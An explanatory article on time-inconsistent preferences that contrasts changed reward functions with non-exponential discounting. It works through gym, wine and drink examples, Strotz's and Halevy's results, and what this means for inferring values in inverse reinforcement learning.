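# Time-inconsistent preferences: telling a changed reward function from a non-exponential discount function when values are inferred from choices

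## What are reward functions, discount functions and time-inconsistent preferences?

Preferences are time-inconsistent when a person's ranking of the same future options changes merely because time passes. For example, someone decides on Sunday to start a diet on Monday, but on Monday would rather start on Tuesday, despite having learned nothing new about diets. Economists have had a formal theory of such reversals since the 1950s. Psychologists have studied them in animals and people, and computer scientists now encounter them when writing programs that infer people's values from their behavior.

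Choices over time are usually described with a reward function and a discount function. The reward function gives the number an agent assigns to an outcome or action at the moment it occurs, which economists call flow utility or instantaneous utility. The discount function gives the weight the agent puts on a reward according to when it arrives. Either could explain the postponed diet. The person may have come to value different things overnight, or their values may have stayed the same while the weights changed. An observer who wants to learn the person's values needs to know which happened, but the choice to postpone looks the same in both cases.

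### Rewards, policies and the discounted sum

Economists and computer scientists both model sequences of decisions as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of states (the situations an agent can be in), actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. In chess, the state is the position on the board and an action is a legal move. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets the reward at 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action.

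To compare two courses of action, the agent multiplies each reward by the weight for its delay and adds up the results. If the rewards are r₀ now, r₁ one period from now and so on, and D(k) is the weight at delay k, the course is worth

D(0)r₀ + D(1)r₁ + D(2)r₂ + …

with D(0) set to 1. Where chance plays a part, the agent takes the average over what might happen. Because the rewards enter a sum, their sizes matter and not just their order. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 rank three outcomes exactly as rewards of 1, 2 and 30 do, but only in the second case is the best outcome worth a long wait.

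The agent discounts pleasure and pain, not payments. Ericson and Laibson (2018), in *Intertemporal Choice*, trace this point to Frank Ramsey, who noted in 1928 that anyone able to borrow and lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year, however impatient they are. Dollars are still convenient for examples, so the one below treats a dollar as a unit of reward enjoyed on the day it arrives.

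*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training programs by trial, error and reward), gives several reasons for discounting future rewards. Discounting can express an agent's time preference, it can stand in for an unknown stopping time, and it makes learning more stable by reducing the errors that distant rewards introduce. A weight of 0.9 on tomorrow's reward might therefore reflect impatience, or a one-in-ten chance that the process ends before tomorrow.

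### Three discount functions

Under exponential discounting, the weight at delay k is δ^k, so each further period multiplies it by the same factor δ. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight is 1/(1+ck) for some c above zero. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a compromise between the two, gives a weight of 1 now and βδ^k at every later delay, where β is a penalty factor between 0 and 1 applied once, however long the delay. When β is 1, this is exponential discounting.

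| Delay in periods | Exponential (δ = 0.97) | Hyperbolic (c = 1) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.6, δ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.970 | 0.500 | 0.594 |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.333 | 0.588 |
| 5 | 0.859 | 0.167 | 0.571 |
| 10 | 0.737 | 0.091 | 0.543 |
| 30 | 0.401 | 0.032 | 0.444 |

The exponential and quasi-hyperbolic columns use the parameters with which Laibson (1997) drew the curves in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. The hyperbolic column falls so steeply only because c is set to 1; a smaller c or a shorter period would flatten it. Time inconsistency depends less on the levels than on how fast each column falls from one row to the next. The exponential weight loses 3% every period. The hyperbolic weight loses half its value in the first period and a third of the remainder in the second, but only about 3% between delays 30 and 31. The quasi-hyperbolic weight drops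 by about 41% in the first period and by 1% in each period after that.

Psychologists introduced the hyperbola, fitting it to experiments on animals and later on people. Laibson took the quasi-hyperbolic form from a 1968 model by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, in which the weights described how much one generation cares about the next. He applied it to a single person at different dates. The quasi-hyperbolic form was appealing because it keeps the hyperbola's steep start and is nearly as easy to work with as the exponential. According to Ericson and Laibson, estimates typically put β well below 1 and δ close to 1.

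### A reversal in small numbers

Suppose a person discounts a reward k days away by the hyperbolic weight 1/(1+k), and can have $100 on one day or $110 the day after. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) use this pair in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to illustrate hyperbolic discounting. If the $100 is available today, it is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If the same pair is 30 and 31 days away, the values are 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. As the days pass, this preference reverses. The two options are tied when the $100 is nine days away (100/10 = 110/11), and after that the person prefers the $100.

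The quasi-hyperbolic weights in the table also produce a flip, but it comes later. One day ahead, the person still prefers the $110, which is valued at 64.7 against 59.4 for the $100. They switch only on the day the $100 is due, when it is valued at 100 and the $110 at 65.3. An exponential discounter has the same preference at every distance, for the $110 if δ = 0.97 and for the $100 if δ is below about 0.91.

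The evaluation date is the day on which a person ranks the options, and the delivery date is the day on which an outcome arrives. Preferences are time-consistent if the ranking of two dated outcomes stays the same as the evaluation date changes. They are stationary if, on a single evaluation date, delaying both options equally never changes their ranking. Someone who today prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, violates stationarity but has not yet changed their mind. They will change it if their rankings depend only on delays and not on calendar dates, a property called time invariance. On day 30, they will then prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day, reversing their earlier ranking.

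The same thing happens with costs. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) describes a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. Asked on February 1, nearly everyone would choose the seven hours, but on April 1 most of us would put the work off. O'Donoghue and Rabin offer this as a common observation, not an experimental result. With β = 0.6 and δ = 1, the discounted costs in February are 4.2 for the seven hours and 4.8 for the eight, so the seven hours are preferred. On April 1 the seven hours are no longer discounted and their cost rises to 7, while the eight hours still cost 4.8, so the preference reverses.

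In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Robert Strotz (1956) imagined someone who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over a period of time and chooses the plan that looks best today. If this person may reconsider the plan later, Strotz asked, "will he abide by it or disobey it"? He assumed that everything the person expected about their future desires and means turns out to be true, so surprise or ignorance could not explain a change of plan. He concluded that the person will generally not keep to the plan unless they discount the future exponentially.

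The weight someone gives to drinking champagne next September 26 may depend on how far off that day is, or on the fact that it is their birthday. Strotz counted only the first effect as discounting, and only that effect changes as the day approaches. The birthday belongs in the reward function as a dated reward, meaning one that depends on the delivery date. Dated rewards alone do not make anyone inconsistent, because a person can know in January that champagne will be worth more in September, plan for it, and never have cause to revise the plan.

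### The gym membership

Skalse and Abate (2025) give a small example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person can buy a gym membership or go home. After buying it, the person can exercise or go home, and after exercising, the person enjoys the benefits. Going home ends the episode. The rewards are −1 for buying, −16 for exercising, 30 for the benefits and 0 for going home. A reward delayed by k steps has weight 1/(1+k).

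At the start, the exercise is one period away and the benefits are two, so the three possible courses are worth:

- buy, exercise, enjoy: −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1
- buy, then go home: −1
- go home at once: 0

At first, the best plan is to join the gym and exercise. One period later, the person is at the gym with a membership. The exercise is now immediate and the benefits are one period away, so exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. Going home is worth 0, so the person now prefers to go home.

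The person's choice reversed because the discount weights changed by different factors. Between the two calculations, the weight on the effort doubled, from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefits rose only by half, from 1/3 to 1/2. Exponential weights would have grown by the same factor, so exercising could not have switched from worthwhile to not worthwhile. The rewards themselves stayed the same, at −16 for the effort and 30 for the benefits. The price of the membership doesn't explain the reversal either, since the person has already paid it and it drops out of the second sum. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting also produces the reversal. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the plan is worth −1 + 0.5 × (−16 + 30) = 6 at the start, and exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1 at the gym.

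How a person with time-inconsistent preferences acts depends on how they deal with the coming disagreement between their present and future preferences, as well as on their reward and discount functions. Skalse and Abate distinguish three types of agent.

In each state, a naive agent works out the plan that looks best from there and takes the first step, wrongly expecting to carry out the rest. It buys the membership, recalculates at the gym, and goes home. Measured from the start, this course of action is worth −1, the worst of the three.

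A sophisticated agent foresees its later choices and plans around them. It reasons backwards from the gym, where it would choose to go home. Buying would therefore lead to −1 rather than 1, while going home at once is worth 0, so it never buys.

A resolute agent keeps its first plan. It continues to use the weights it had at the start, so at the gym it still counts the effort at 1/2 and the benefits at 1/3, finds that exercising is worth −8 + 10 = 2, and exercises. To do this, it has to remember how long ago it started, and it may act differently in the same state depending on when it gets there.

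A sophisticated agent still does not exercise, but it has a reason to commit, which means giving up or penalising a future option in advance. Suppose the person signs a contract at the start that imposes a penalty of 2 for walking out of the gym. Exercising (−1) is then better than leaving (−2), so the person exercises and avoids the penalty. The contract raises the value of the outcome, as judged at the start, from 0 to 1, so a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 1 in value to get it. Strotz had described both responses, which he called precommitment and consistent planning, and he called people who never notice the problem "spendthrifts". A naive agent sees no use for the contract, because it expects to exercise anyway.

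Real people may well fall between sophistication and naivety. O'Donoghue and Rabin point to alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as signs of sophistication, and to people who keep predicting that they will have the willpower to quit smoking tomorrow as signs of naivety. Even slight naivety can change what someone does. Suppose the quasi-hyperbolic gym-goer with β = 0.5 knows about her bias but underestimates it, believing that her β at the gym will be 0.54. She then predicts that exercising will be worth −16 + 16.2, just above zero. So she buys the membership but goes home without exercising, as a fully naive person would.

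### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, rather than deriving behaviour from a given reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem as extracting a reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. One motive is that people often cannot write down the reward they have in mind, even when they can demonstrate the behaviour they want, such as scrambling an egg well. Rawat and Rust believe the largest published application is a model of travellers' route preferences that Google Maps researchers estimated from 110 million trips. Econometricians have a similar method, dynamic discrete choice, which estimates utilities from sequences of choices among a few actions. They often use it to predict how people would respond to an untried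 tax or rule.

Both methods need a model of the chooser, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. Without one, behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. A person who walks past the gym may dislike exercise, or may love it and be bad at getting what they love. The most common assumption in IRL is that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with some random slips. This assumption handles systematic mistakes poorly. Evans and colleagues describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats each cigarette as either a preference or a random slip may predict the next cigarette well but still be wrong about what the smoker values. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, raise a similar worry about people whose early choices are misleading because they are still learning how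 to get what they want.

In the gym example, the naive, sophisticated and resolute agents have the same reward function and the same discount function, but they behave differently because they plan differently. An observer who mistakes the naive agent for a consistent planner would need another explanation for why someone buys a membership and then leaves, and might infer that the person enjoys having a membership.

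### Changed values or changed weights

A changing reward function can also explain why the gym-goer changes her mind. Suppose she does not discount at all. At the start she values the exercise at −16 and the benefits at 30, so joining and exercising is worth 13. At the gym, she values the same exercise at −31. The benefits are still 30, so exercising is now worth −1 and she goes home. Her reward function is evaluator-dependent, meaning that it varies with the date of evaluation, so she disagrees with her earlier self about the value of the same workout. A dated reward involves no such disagreement, because someone who expects to enjoy champagne on her birthday expects this in both January and September.

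Economists have not always used separate terms for the two descriptions. Strotz wrote that a man drops yesterday's plan because he is "a different person with a new discount function", not because his tastes have changed unexpectedly. Laibson calls the same shift a "preference change", and O'Donoghue and Rabin write of a person whose tastes will have changed by the time she acts. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, uses "changing utility functions" as the general term, and notes that the change can be in the instantaneous utility or in the function that evaluates the whole period.

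Both explanations fit the purchase and the walk home, but the difference matters to an observer who wants to help. If only the weights changed, exercise has a downside of 16 and a benefit of 30 for this person every day, and by walking home she failed to follow a plan that served her values. If her values changed, the downside was 16 when she bought the membership and 31 when she had to use it.

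## Why does only exponential discounting keep plans stable?

The hyperbolic gym-goer gave up her plan because her weights on effort and benefits grew by different factors. Strotz proved that every discount function except the exponential can produce such a change of mind if the weight on a reward depends only on its delay and the person applies the same weights afresh on each evaluation date. Under these conditions, her preferences are time-consistent across all possible choices only if the weights have the form δ^k. In Strotz's example, someone who decides in 1956 how to split their spending between 1957 and 1958 will confirm the split in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years has not changed.

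Only exponential discounting keeps plans stable across all possible choices. A hyperbolic discounter still keeps many of its plans, because in many choices one option is so much better that the shift in weights doesn't change which one it prefers.

### A proof from adjacent dates

Suppose a person is indifferent between a reward x at delay k and a reward y at delay k + 1. Then

D(k)x = D(k+1)y.

One period later, both rewards are one period closer. If the person is still indifferent, then

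D(k−1)x = D(k)y.

Dividing one equation by the other removes the rewards and leaves

D(k)/D(k−1) = D(k+1)/D(k).

This has to hold for every k from 1 upwards, so each weight is the same fraction of the weight before it. Call the fraction δ. Since D(0) = 1, it follows that D(1) = δ, D(2) = δ², and in general D(k) = δ^k. In the other direction, when one period passes under exponential weights, every remaining weight grows by the factor 1/δ. All the totals grow by that factor too, so their order stays the same. (The proof takes the weights to be above zero. Not discounting at all is the case δ = 1.)

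The proof uses exact indifference, but when the ratio of successive weights varies, a range of rewards will cause reversals. Under the hyperbolic weights with c = 1, a reward due tomorrow has half the weight of one due today, while a reward due in ten days has 10/11 of the weight of one due in nine. Suppose a person must choose between a reward of 100 and a smaller one a day earlier. When the smaller reward is nine days away, they will plan to wait for the 100 if the smaller reward is below about 91. When the smaller reward is immediate, they will wait only if it is below 50. Any amount between these thresholds produces a reversal. For the quasi-hyperbolic weights with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, the thresholds are 99 and about 59.

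*General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) describes an agent that gives full weight to the present step and the next one, and none to anything later. At any step it can stop and collect a reward, which is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At first the agent plans to collect the 2/3 at the second step. When it gets there, the 3/4 has come within its horizon, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.9 would plan from the start to collect the 3/4 and would do so.

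However, small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent's loss, judged by its first set of weights, is limited by how much the weights on future dates change from one evaluation date to the next. For example, an agent that discounts with δ = 0.9 but can look only 50 steps ahead is inconsistent for the same reason as the two-step agent, but if rewards lie between 0 and 1, it loses at most about 0.05 out of a possible total of about 9.

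### Weights attached to calendar dates

In Strotz's theorem the weights move along with the person, so a reward ten days off has the same weight whatever today's date is. Lattimore and Hutter drop this restriction and let the agent use a different set of weights on each evaluation date. Write W(e, d) for the weight that the agent gives, on evaluation date e, to a reward delivered on date d. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for each e, there is a positive number α such that

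W(e, d) = α × W(1, d) for every d from e onwards.

The weights used on different evaluation dates must be proportional. Moving to a new evaluation date then multiplies every total by the same number, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Without proportionality, the relative weight of some two delivery dates changes between evaluation dates, and a suitable pair of rewards will produce a reversal, as in the hyperbolic case above.

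The exponential result is the special case in which weights depend only on delay. In that case W(2, d+1) = W(1, d), because both refer to the same delay. Proportionality requires W(2, d+1) = α × W(1, d+1). Together, these equations give W(1, d+1) = W(1, d)/α, so each weight is again a fixed fraction of the one before.

An agent that attaches its weights to calendar dates can use any weights and remain consistent, as long as it keeps them. Someone who cares equally about every year up to 2060 and not at all about later years is consistent. Someone who always cares equally about the next 30 years and not at all about later ones is inconsistent, although the two people have the same weights in 2030. Lattimore and Hutter also mention weights that fall as a power of the date, such as 1/t². An agent with these weights counts the next period a quarter as much as the present one at date 1, and about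 83% as much at date 10. It becomes more patient with age but never revises a plan. If the gym-goer had attached her weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to dates instead of delays, she would have exercised, because she would have calculated the same sum at the gym as the resolute agent.

Even a hyperbolic discounter can be consistent. *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency* (Drouhin, 2019) gives an example in which a reward delivered on date d has weight e/d when evaluated on date e. At delay k the weight is e/(e + k), or 1/(1 + k/e), which is a hyperbola with c = 1/e. An experimenter who tested this person on only one day would see ordinary hyperbolic discounting. On day 1 the person prefers $100 at once to $110 on day 2, but $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. By day 30, c has shrunk to 1/30, so the $110 is worth about $106.50 and the person still waits for it.

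Conversely, exponential discounting on every date does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a person discounts with δ = 0.97 on day 1 and δ = 0.85 on day 30. On day 1 they plan to wait for the $110, since 0.97 × 110 is more than 100. On day 30 they take the $100, since 0.85 × 110 is 93.5. The plan changes because the two sets of weights, though both exponential, are not proportional to each other.

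### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties that are easy to run together. All three can be read off from a person's answers to three questions:

- on day 1, do you prefer $100 on day 1 or $110 on day 2?
- on day 1, do you prefer $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31?
- on day 30, do you prefer $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31?

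If preferences are stationary, the two day-1 answers match. If they are time-invariant, the day-1 and day-30 answers about an immediate $100 match. If they are time-consistent, the day-1 and day-30 answers about payments on days 30 and 31 match.

Halevy's main theoretical result is that any two of these properties imply the third. If preferences are stationary, the day-1 answer about payments on days 30 and 31 matches the day-1 answer about immediate payments. If preferences are also time-invariant, that answer matches the day-30 answer about days 30 and 31. The day-1 and day-30 answers about days 30 and 31 are therefore the same, which is time consistency. The other two combinations work the same way. The argument holds for any payments, any gap between them and any two evaluation dates, and it does not involve a discount function.

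So nobody can violate just one of the three. If $100 and $110 are the only possible answers, there are four patterns, counting two patterns as the same if they differ only by swapping the amounts throughout. The discounters described so far produce all four.

| Discounting | Day 1: $100 now or $110 next day | Day 1: $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31 | Day 30: $100 now or $110 next day | Properties satisfied |
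|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ always 0.97 | $110 | $110 | $110 | all three |
| Hyperbolic, c always 1 | $100 | $110 | $100 | time invariance only |
| Hyperbolic, c = 1/e on date e | $100 | $110 | $110 | time consistency only |
| Exponential, δ falls from 0.97 to 0.85 | $110 | $110 | $100 | stationarity only |

### The unstated assumption of time invariance

Halevy observes that most of the literature has implicitly assumed time invariance. Under that assumption, only the patterns in the top two rows can occur. Stationarity and time consistency then imply each other, so a researcher can test both by asking the two day-1 questions, without returning on day 30. If people also add up discounted rewards, and the rewards do not depend on dates, stationarity requires exponential weights. A researcher who starts from these assumptions will therefore attribute every inconsistency to non-exponential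 discounting, because nothing else in the model can vary.

This can lead to two kinds of mistake. The first is to see present bias where there is none. The person in the bottom row plans to wait and then doesn't, which looks like present bias, although their discounting was exponential on both days. The gym-goer also looks present-biased, although she did not discount at all and instead came to dislike the exercise more. Time invariance excludes evaluator-dependent rewards like hers. The second mistake is to label the person with c = 1/e "time-inconsistent" on day 1, although they never change their mind. The bottom-row pattern also occurs in practice. Halevy asked students all three questions and found stationary preferences in about half of those who made inconsistent choices.

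Drouhin traces the confusion to two separate derivations of exponential discounting. The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived it from stationarity in 1960, and Strotz had derived it from time consistency. Because both routes led to the same formula, later writers treated the two properties as one. Koopmans himself did not equate them. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, quote a 1964 paper in which he and two colleagues warned that their postulates were "concerned with only one ordering", the one that guides decisions in the present.

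According to Millner and Heal, Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv made this assumption in a laboratory study where subjects chose payments on behalf of a group whose members had different discount factors. Subjects chose between 105 now and 160 one period later, and between the same amounts with both delayed by one more period. Nearly all of them violated stationarity, and Jackson and Yariv concluded that their collective preferences were time-inconsistent. But the subjects never faced the delayed choice again after a period had passed, so the study could not show whether they would have changed their minds.

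Suppose a group has one member with a discount factor of δ = 0.8 and one with δ = 0.4, and a planner adds up their discounted rewards. The combined weights are 2 now, 1.2 after one period and 0.8 after two. The planner prefers 105 now to 160 next period, by 210 to 192, but if both rewards are delayed by one more period, the planner prefers the 160, by 128 to 126. If the planner counts the members equally again when the next period comes, the plan reverses. If each member's influence instead shrinks by that member's own discount factor, the patient member now counts twice as much as the impatient one, the totals are still 128 and 126, and the plan stands. Millner and Heal prove that this second rule is the only way for such a planner to be consistent. They also think it is often the fairer one. For example, if two sisters share an inheritance and one spends hers quickly, a planner who returns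 after ten years and divides the remainder equally penalises the one who saved.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have inherited the assumption. Skalse and Abate define temporal consistency by comparing two streams of rewards under the weights d(t) and again under d(t + n), keeping the function d and the rewards the same. Under this definition, only exponential discounting is consistent, as in Strotz's theorem. An IRL method built on it can attribute a preference reversal to the discount function but not to a change in values.

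### Wine today, wine in ten days

In his blog post *Time consistency and stationarity*, Schwarz argues that time invariance is a stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose you like an occasional glass of wine, but not every day. You had none yesterday and will have none tomorrow, but you know you will have some in nine days. You may reasonably want wine today but not in ten days. This violates stationarity, since adding ten days to both options changes their ranking. Your preferences are still time-consistent, because when the tenth day comes you will still prefer to go without.

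Halevy's result implies that your preferences must then violate time invariance. Today you prefer wine now, and in ten days you will prefer no wine now. But it would be odd to say that your tastes had changed, because on both days you like wine after a dry day and would skip it after a day with wine, and only the context differs. Schwarz concludes that whether you prefer X at one time over Y at another depends on what you expect to get before and after, and that ignoring this makes preferences appear to reverse when nobody has changed their mind.

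One solution is to assume separability, meaning that the ranking of what happens on some dates does not depend on what happens on the others. Halevy states in a footnote that the paper imposes no separability restrictions. Schwarz thinks this is false, because if what happens on other dates can affect the ranking, it is unclear what a preference between two dated payments is.

Halevy's footnote accurately describes the proof, which works for any ranking of dated outcomes. The result allows someone to violate two of the properties and satisfy one, as the wine drinker does, so the wine drinker is not a counterexample. The ranking is also well defined without separability if we hold the rest of the person's life fixed, including the wine on day nine. But then we no longer have any reason to expect time invariance, because the fixed events come closer as the days pass.

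Schwarz's suspicion is better supported when the options are whole streams of consumption. Millner and Heal restate the three properties for streams, allowing preferences to depend on past consumption, and any two still imply the third. But they point out that time invariance then makes preferences independent of history, so yesterday's wine cannot affect today's ranking. Stationarity means that adding the same first day to the start of two streams never changes their order, so today's wine cannot affect the ranking of what follows. Anyone who assumes time invariance and time consistency is therefore committed to a form of separability, even if they don't list it as an assumption.

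Schwarz proposes defining preferences over whole lives, including the past, and requiring the same ranking on two dates only when the surroundings are also the same. The wine drinker satisfies this weaker invariance and is time-consistent but violates stationarity, so Halevy's result no longer holds.

The theorem about discount functions still holds, because the reward can depend on context. Lattimore and Hutter's example is a diner who prefers pizza to Chinese food but dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. Pizza is worth 1.0 after Chinese food and 0.7 after pizza, while Chinese food is worth 0.8 after pizza and 0.5 after Chinese food. With exponential discounting, this diner plans to alternate between the two and does so. An observer who recorded each dinner but ignored the one before it would think the diner's preference reversed every evening.

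## When can changed preferences be described as a changed reward function?

Strotz's theorem holds the reward function fixed and asks which discount weights lead people to abandon their plans. To compare that explanation with a change in values, we have to let the rewards vary too. Write t for the evaluation date, s for the delivery date and x_s for what a plan delivers on date s. The value of the plan on date t is the sum, over all dates s from t onwards, of

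D(t, s) × R(t, s, x_s).

D(t, s) is a positive weight, the same quantity as W(e, d) above. R(t, s, x) is the number that the person on date t assigns to receiving x on date s. The evaluation date t can therefore affect a plan's value through the weight, the reward or both. Delay is not a separate variable in the formula because it equals s − t.

### Where the evaluation date can enter

Only the product of the weight and the reward affects choices. Drouhin treats the product as a single function and proves that a person is time-consistent, whatever their wealth and the interest rate, exactly when it has the form

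α(t) × w(s, x) + a term that does not depend on x,

with α(t) above zero. The factor α(t) multiplies the value of every plan equally, and the last term is the same for every plan, so neither affects the ranking. What remains, w(s, x), does not involve the evaluation date. Exponential weights fit this form because δ^(s−t) equals δ^s divided by δ^t, which separates the two dates. The hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + s − t) cannot be split in this way.

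The table lists the main cases. R(x) is a reward that depends only on the outcome, R(s, x) is a dated reward, and R(t, x) is an evaluator-dependent one.

| Weight | Reward | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ^(s−t) | R(x) | yes | yes | yes |
| δ^(s−t) | R(s, x) | no | no | yes |
| δ^(s−t) | R(t, x) | yes | no | no |
| depends on delay, not exponential | R(x) | no | yes | no |
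| g(t)^(s−t), where g changes with t | R(x) | yes | no | no |

Each "no" means that the property can fail, though it may still hold in some cases. For instance, if all of a person's rewards double overnight, R(t, x) changes but the person's rankings stay the same.

The birthday champagne belongs in the second row. Even here, the line between reward and discounting is partly a convention. Suppose one person discounts with δ = 0.97 a year and expects to enjoy any given thing equally whenever it comes, while another does not discount but expects to enjoy everything 3% less each year. They rank all plans identically on every date. Drouhin therefore calls the exponential factor a "mathematical artefact" when rewards may depend on the delivery date. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention a similar argument for dropping the discount function, since the environment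 can supply smaller rewards for later delivery. They note that a separate discount function still lets an agent's designer directly adjust how short-sighted the agent is.

A transport ministry that always discounts at 2% a year illustrates the third row. The minister in 2026 values a new road at 10 and a new park at 8, while the successor in 2030 values the road at 8 and the park at 10. Each minister's ranking is stationary, because delaying both projects equally shrinks both values by the same proportion. But the first minister would choose the road for 2035 and the second would choose the park, so the ministry is time-inconsistent. *Separating Discounting from Changing Utility* (Webb, 2026) studies preferences of this kind, both for institutions and for one person whose tastes change. Each decision maker applies their current tastes to all future dates and does not anticipate that those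 tastes will change.

The fourth row covers the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters, and the last row covers people whose exponential discount factor changes, like the one whose δ fell from 0.97 to 0.85. Gan, Hennes and colleagues give an example in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, where an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. At step 0 its discount factor is 0.95, so the options are worth 85.7 and 89.6, and it plans to wait for the 110. At step 1 its discount factor has fallen to 0.75, so the options are worth 56.3 and 46.4, and it prefers the 100.

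The discount factor can also rise over time. Gan and colleagues suggest that people may care little about the future when young and more as they age. Such a person might plan to take the 100 and later decide to wait for the 110, which is the opposite of present bias.

Gan and colleagues also work out what such an agent does if it knows that its discount factor will change. In one of their examples, the factor is 0.1 at the first step and 0.8 afterwards. The agent knows that its later self would not follow the plan it prefers, and it chooses its first action accordingly. It would never take that action from the same starting point if its factor were always 0.1 or always 0.8. An observer therefore could not explain the action by assuming that the agent used either factor throughout.

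### Turning discounting into changed rewards

Any inconsistency that comes from the discount function can be rewritten as a change in the reward function. The quasi-hyperbolic case takes one line of algebra. On date t, a quasi-hyperbolic discounter values a plan at

R(x_t) + βδR(x_{t+1}) + βδ²R(x_{t+2}) + …

Dividing by β gives

(1/β)R(x_t) + δR(x_{t+1}) + δ²R(x_{t+2}) + …

Dividing by β doesn't change the ranking of plans, because β is positive and the same for every plan. But the second line describes an exponential discounter who multiplies the reward of anything that happens today by 1/β. If β = 0.6, today's pleasures and pains are multiplied by about 1.67.

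In the new description, the quasi-hyperbolic gym-goer with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 doesn't discount at all. Before she gets to the gym, she values the exercise at −16 and the benefits at 30. At the gym, she values the exercise at −32 because it is happening today, so exercising is worth −32 + 30 = −2 and she goes home. Her numbers are almost the same as those of the gym-goer whose values had really changed, who valued the exercise at −16 in advance and −31 at the gym.

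The same method works for any discount function D that depends on delay. Pick a factor δ and define a new reward

R*(t, s, x) = R(x) × D(s − t)/δ^(s−t).

An exponential discounter with the reward R* = R(x) × D(s − t)/δ^(s−t) multiplies it by δ^(s−t), which leaves D(s − t) × R(x). Every plan then has the same value on every evaluation date as it did with the discount function D and the reward R, so the person makes the same choices, whether naive, sophisticated or resolute. Similarly, the reward R(x) × (g(t)/δ)^(s−t) reproduces the choices of someone whose exponential discount factor g(t) changes over time.

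This makes claims about the source of inconsistency harder to interpret. *On a Non-Standard Stochastic Control Problem* (2008) describes an investor who always has the same utility function, and calls this crucial for understanding the model. It says the inconsistency comes from discounting and "not from a change in preferences". Yet the same investor can be described as an exponential discounter whose utility function changes with the evaluation date. No choice between investment plans could distinguish the two descriptions.

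However, some of the rewritten reward functions are much less believable than others. The quasi-hyperbolic version, in which things matter more when they happen today, is fairly natural. For the hyperbola 1/(1+k) with δ set to 0.9, the new reward is the old one multiplied by 0.56 at a delay of one period and by 0.26 at a delay of nine. The multiplier then rises, because 0.9^k eventually falls much faster than the hyperbola, and it is above 1 from a delay of 34 periods onwards. Before discounting, this person would therefore have to care less about a workout next week than about one today, but more about a workout in 40 days than about either. With δ set to 1, the multiplier only falls, but then the person has no separate time preference. We cannot determine from behaviour which δ to use, so R* is not unique either.

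### Two drinks on the same day

The translation does not always work in reverse. Suppose that on Monday a person wants tea rather than coffee on Friday afternoon, and on Friday wants coffee. If rewards are fixed, Monday's comparison is between

D(Monday, Friday) × R(tea) and D(Monday, Friday) × R(coffee).

Both drinks arrive on Friday, so both have the same weight. A positive weight can change the size of the difference between their rewards but not its sign. On Monday the person prefers tea only if R(tea) is larger than R(coffee), and in that case they also prefer tea on Friday. This is true of hyperbolic weights, weights tied to the calendar, and weights that change arbitrarily from one day to the next. Letting rewards depend on the date the drink arrives can't explain a change in preference either, because Friday's tea has the same reward whichever day the person evaluates it.

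The only reward changes that can be rewritten as discounting are those that multiply all the rewards on a given delivery date by the same positive number. They may also add the same constant to all of those rewards. R* has this form because its multiplier, D(s − t)/δ^(s−t), does not depend on the outcome. A switch from preferring tea to preferring coffee can't be rewritten this way because it reverses the ranking of two outcomes on the same date.

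This also explains why the gym example is ambiguous. The effort and the benefits arrive on different dates, so each can have its own multiplier. If the value of the effort changes from −16 to −31 while the benefits stay at 30, we can instead keep the effort at −16 and multiply the benefits by 16/31, or about 0.52. The person still goes home, but now she looks present-biased.

A second workout would remove the ambiguity. Suppose the gym offers rowing and running, which have the same later benefits, and in advance the gym-goer values the effort at −16 for rowing and −20 for running. She plans to row. If she has come to dislike rowing in particular, and on the day values it at −31 and running still at −20, she will prefer to run. If she is only present-biased, she gives both efforts more weight on the day and still prefers to row.

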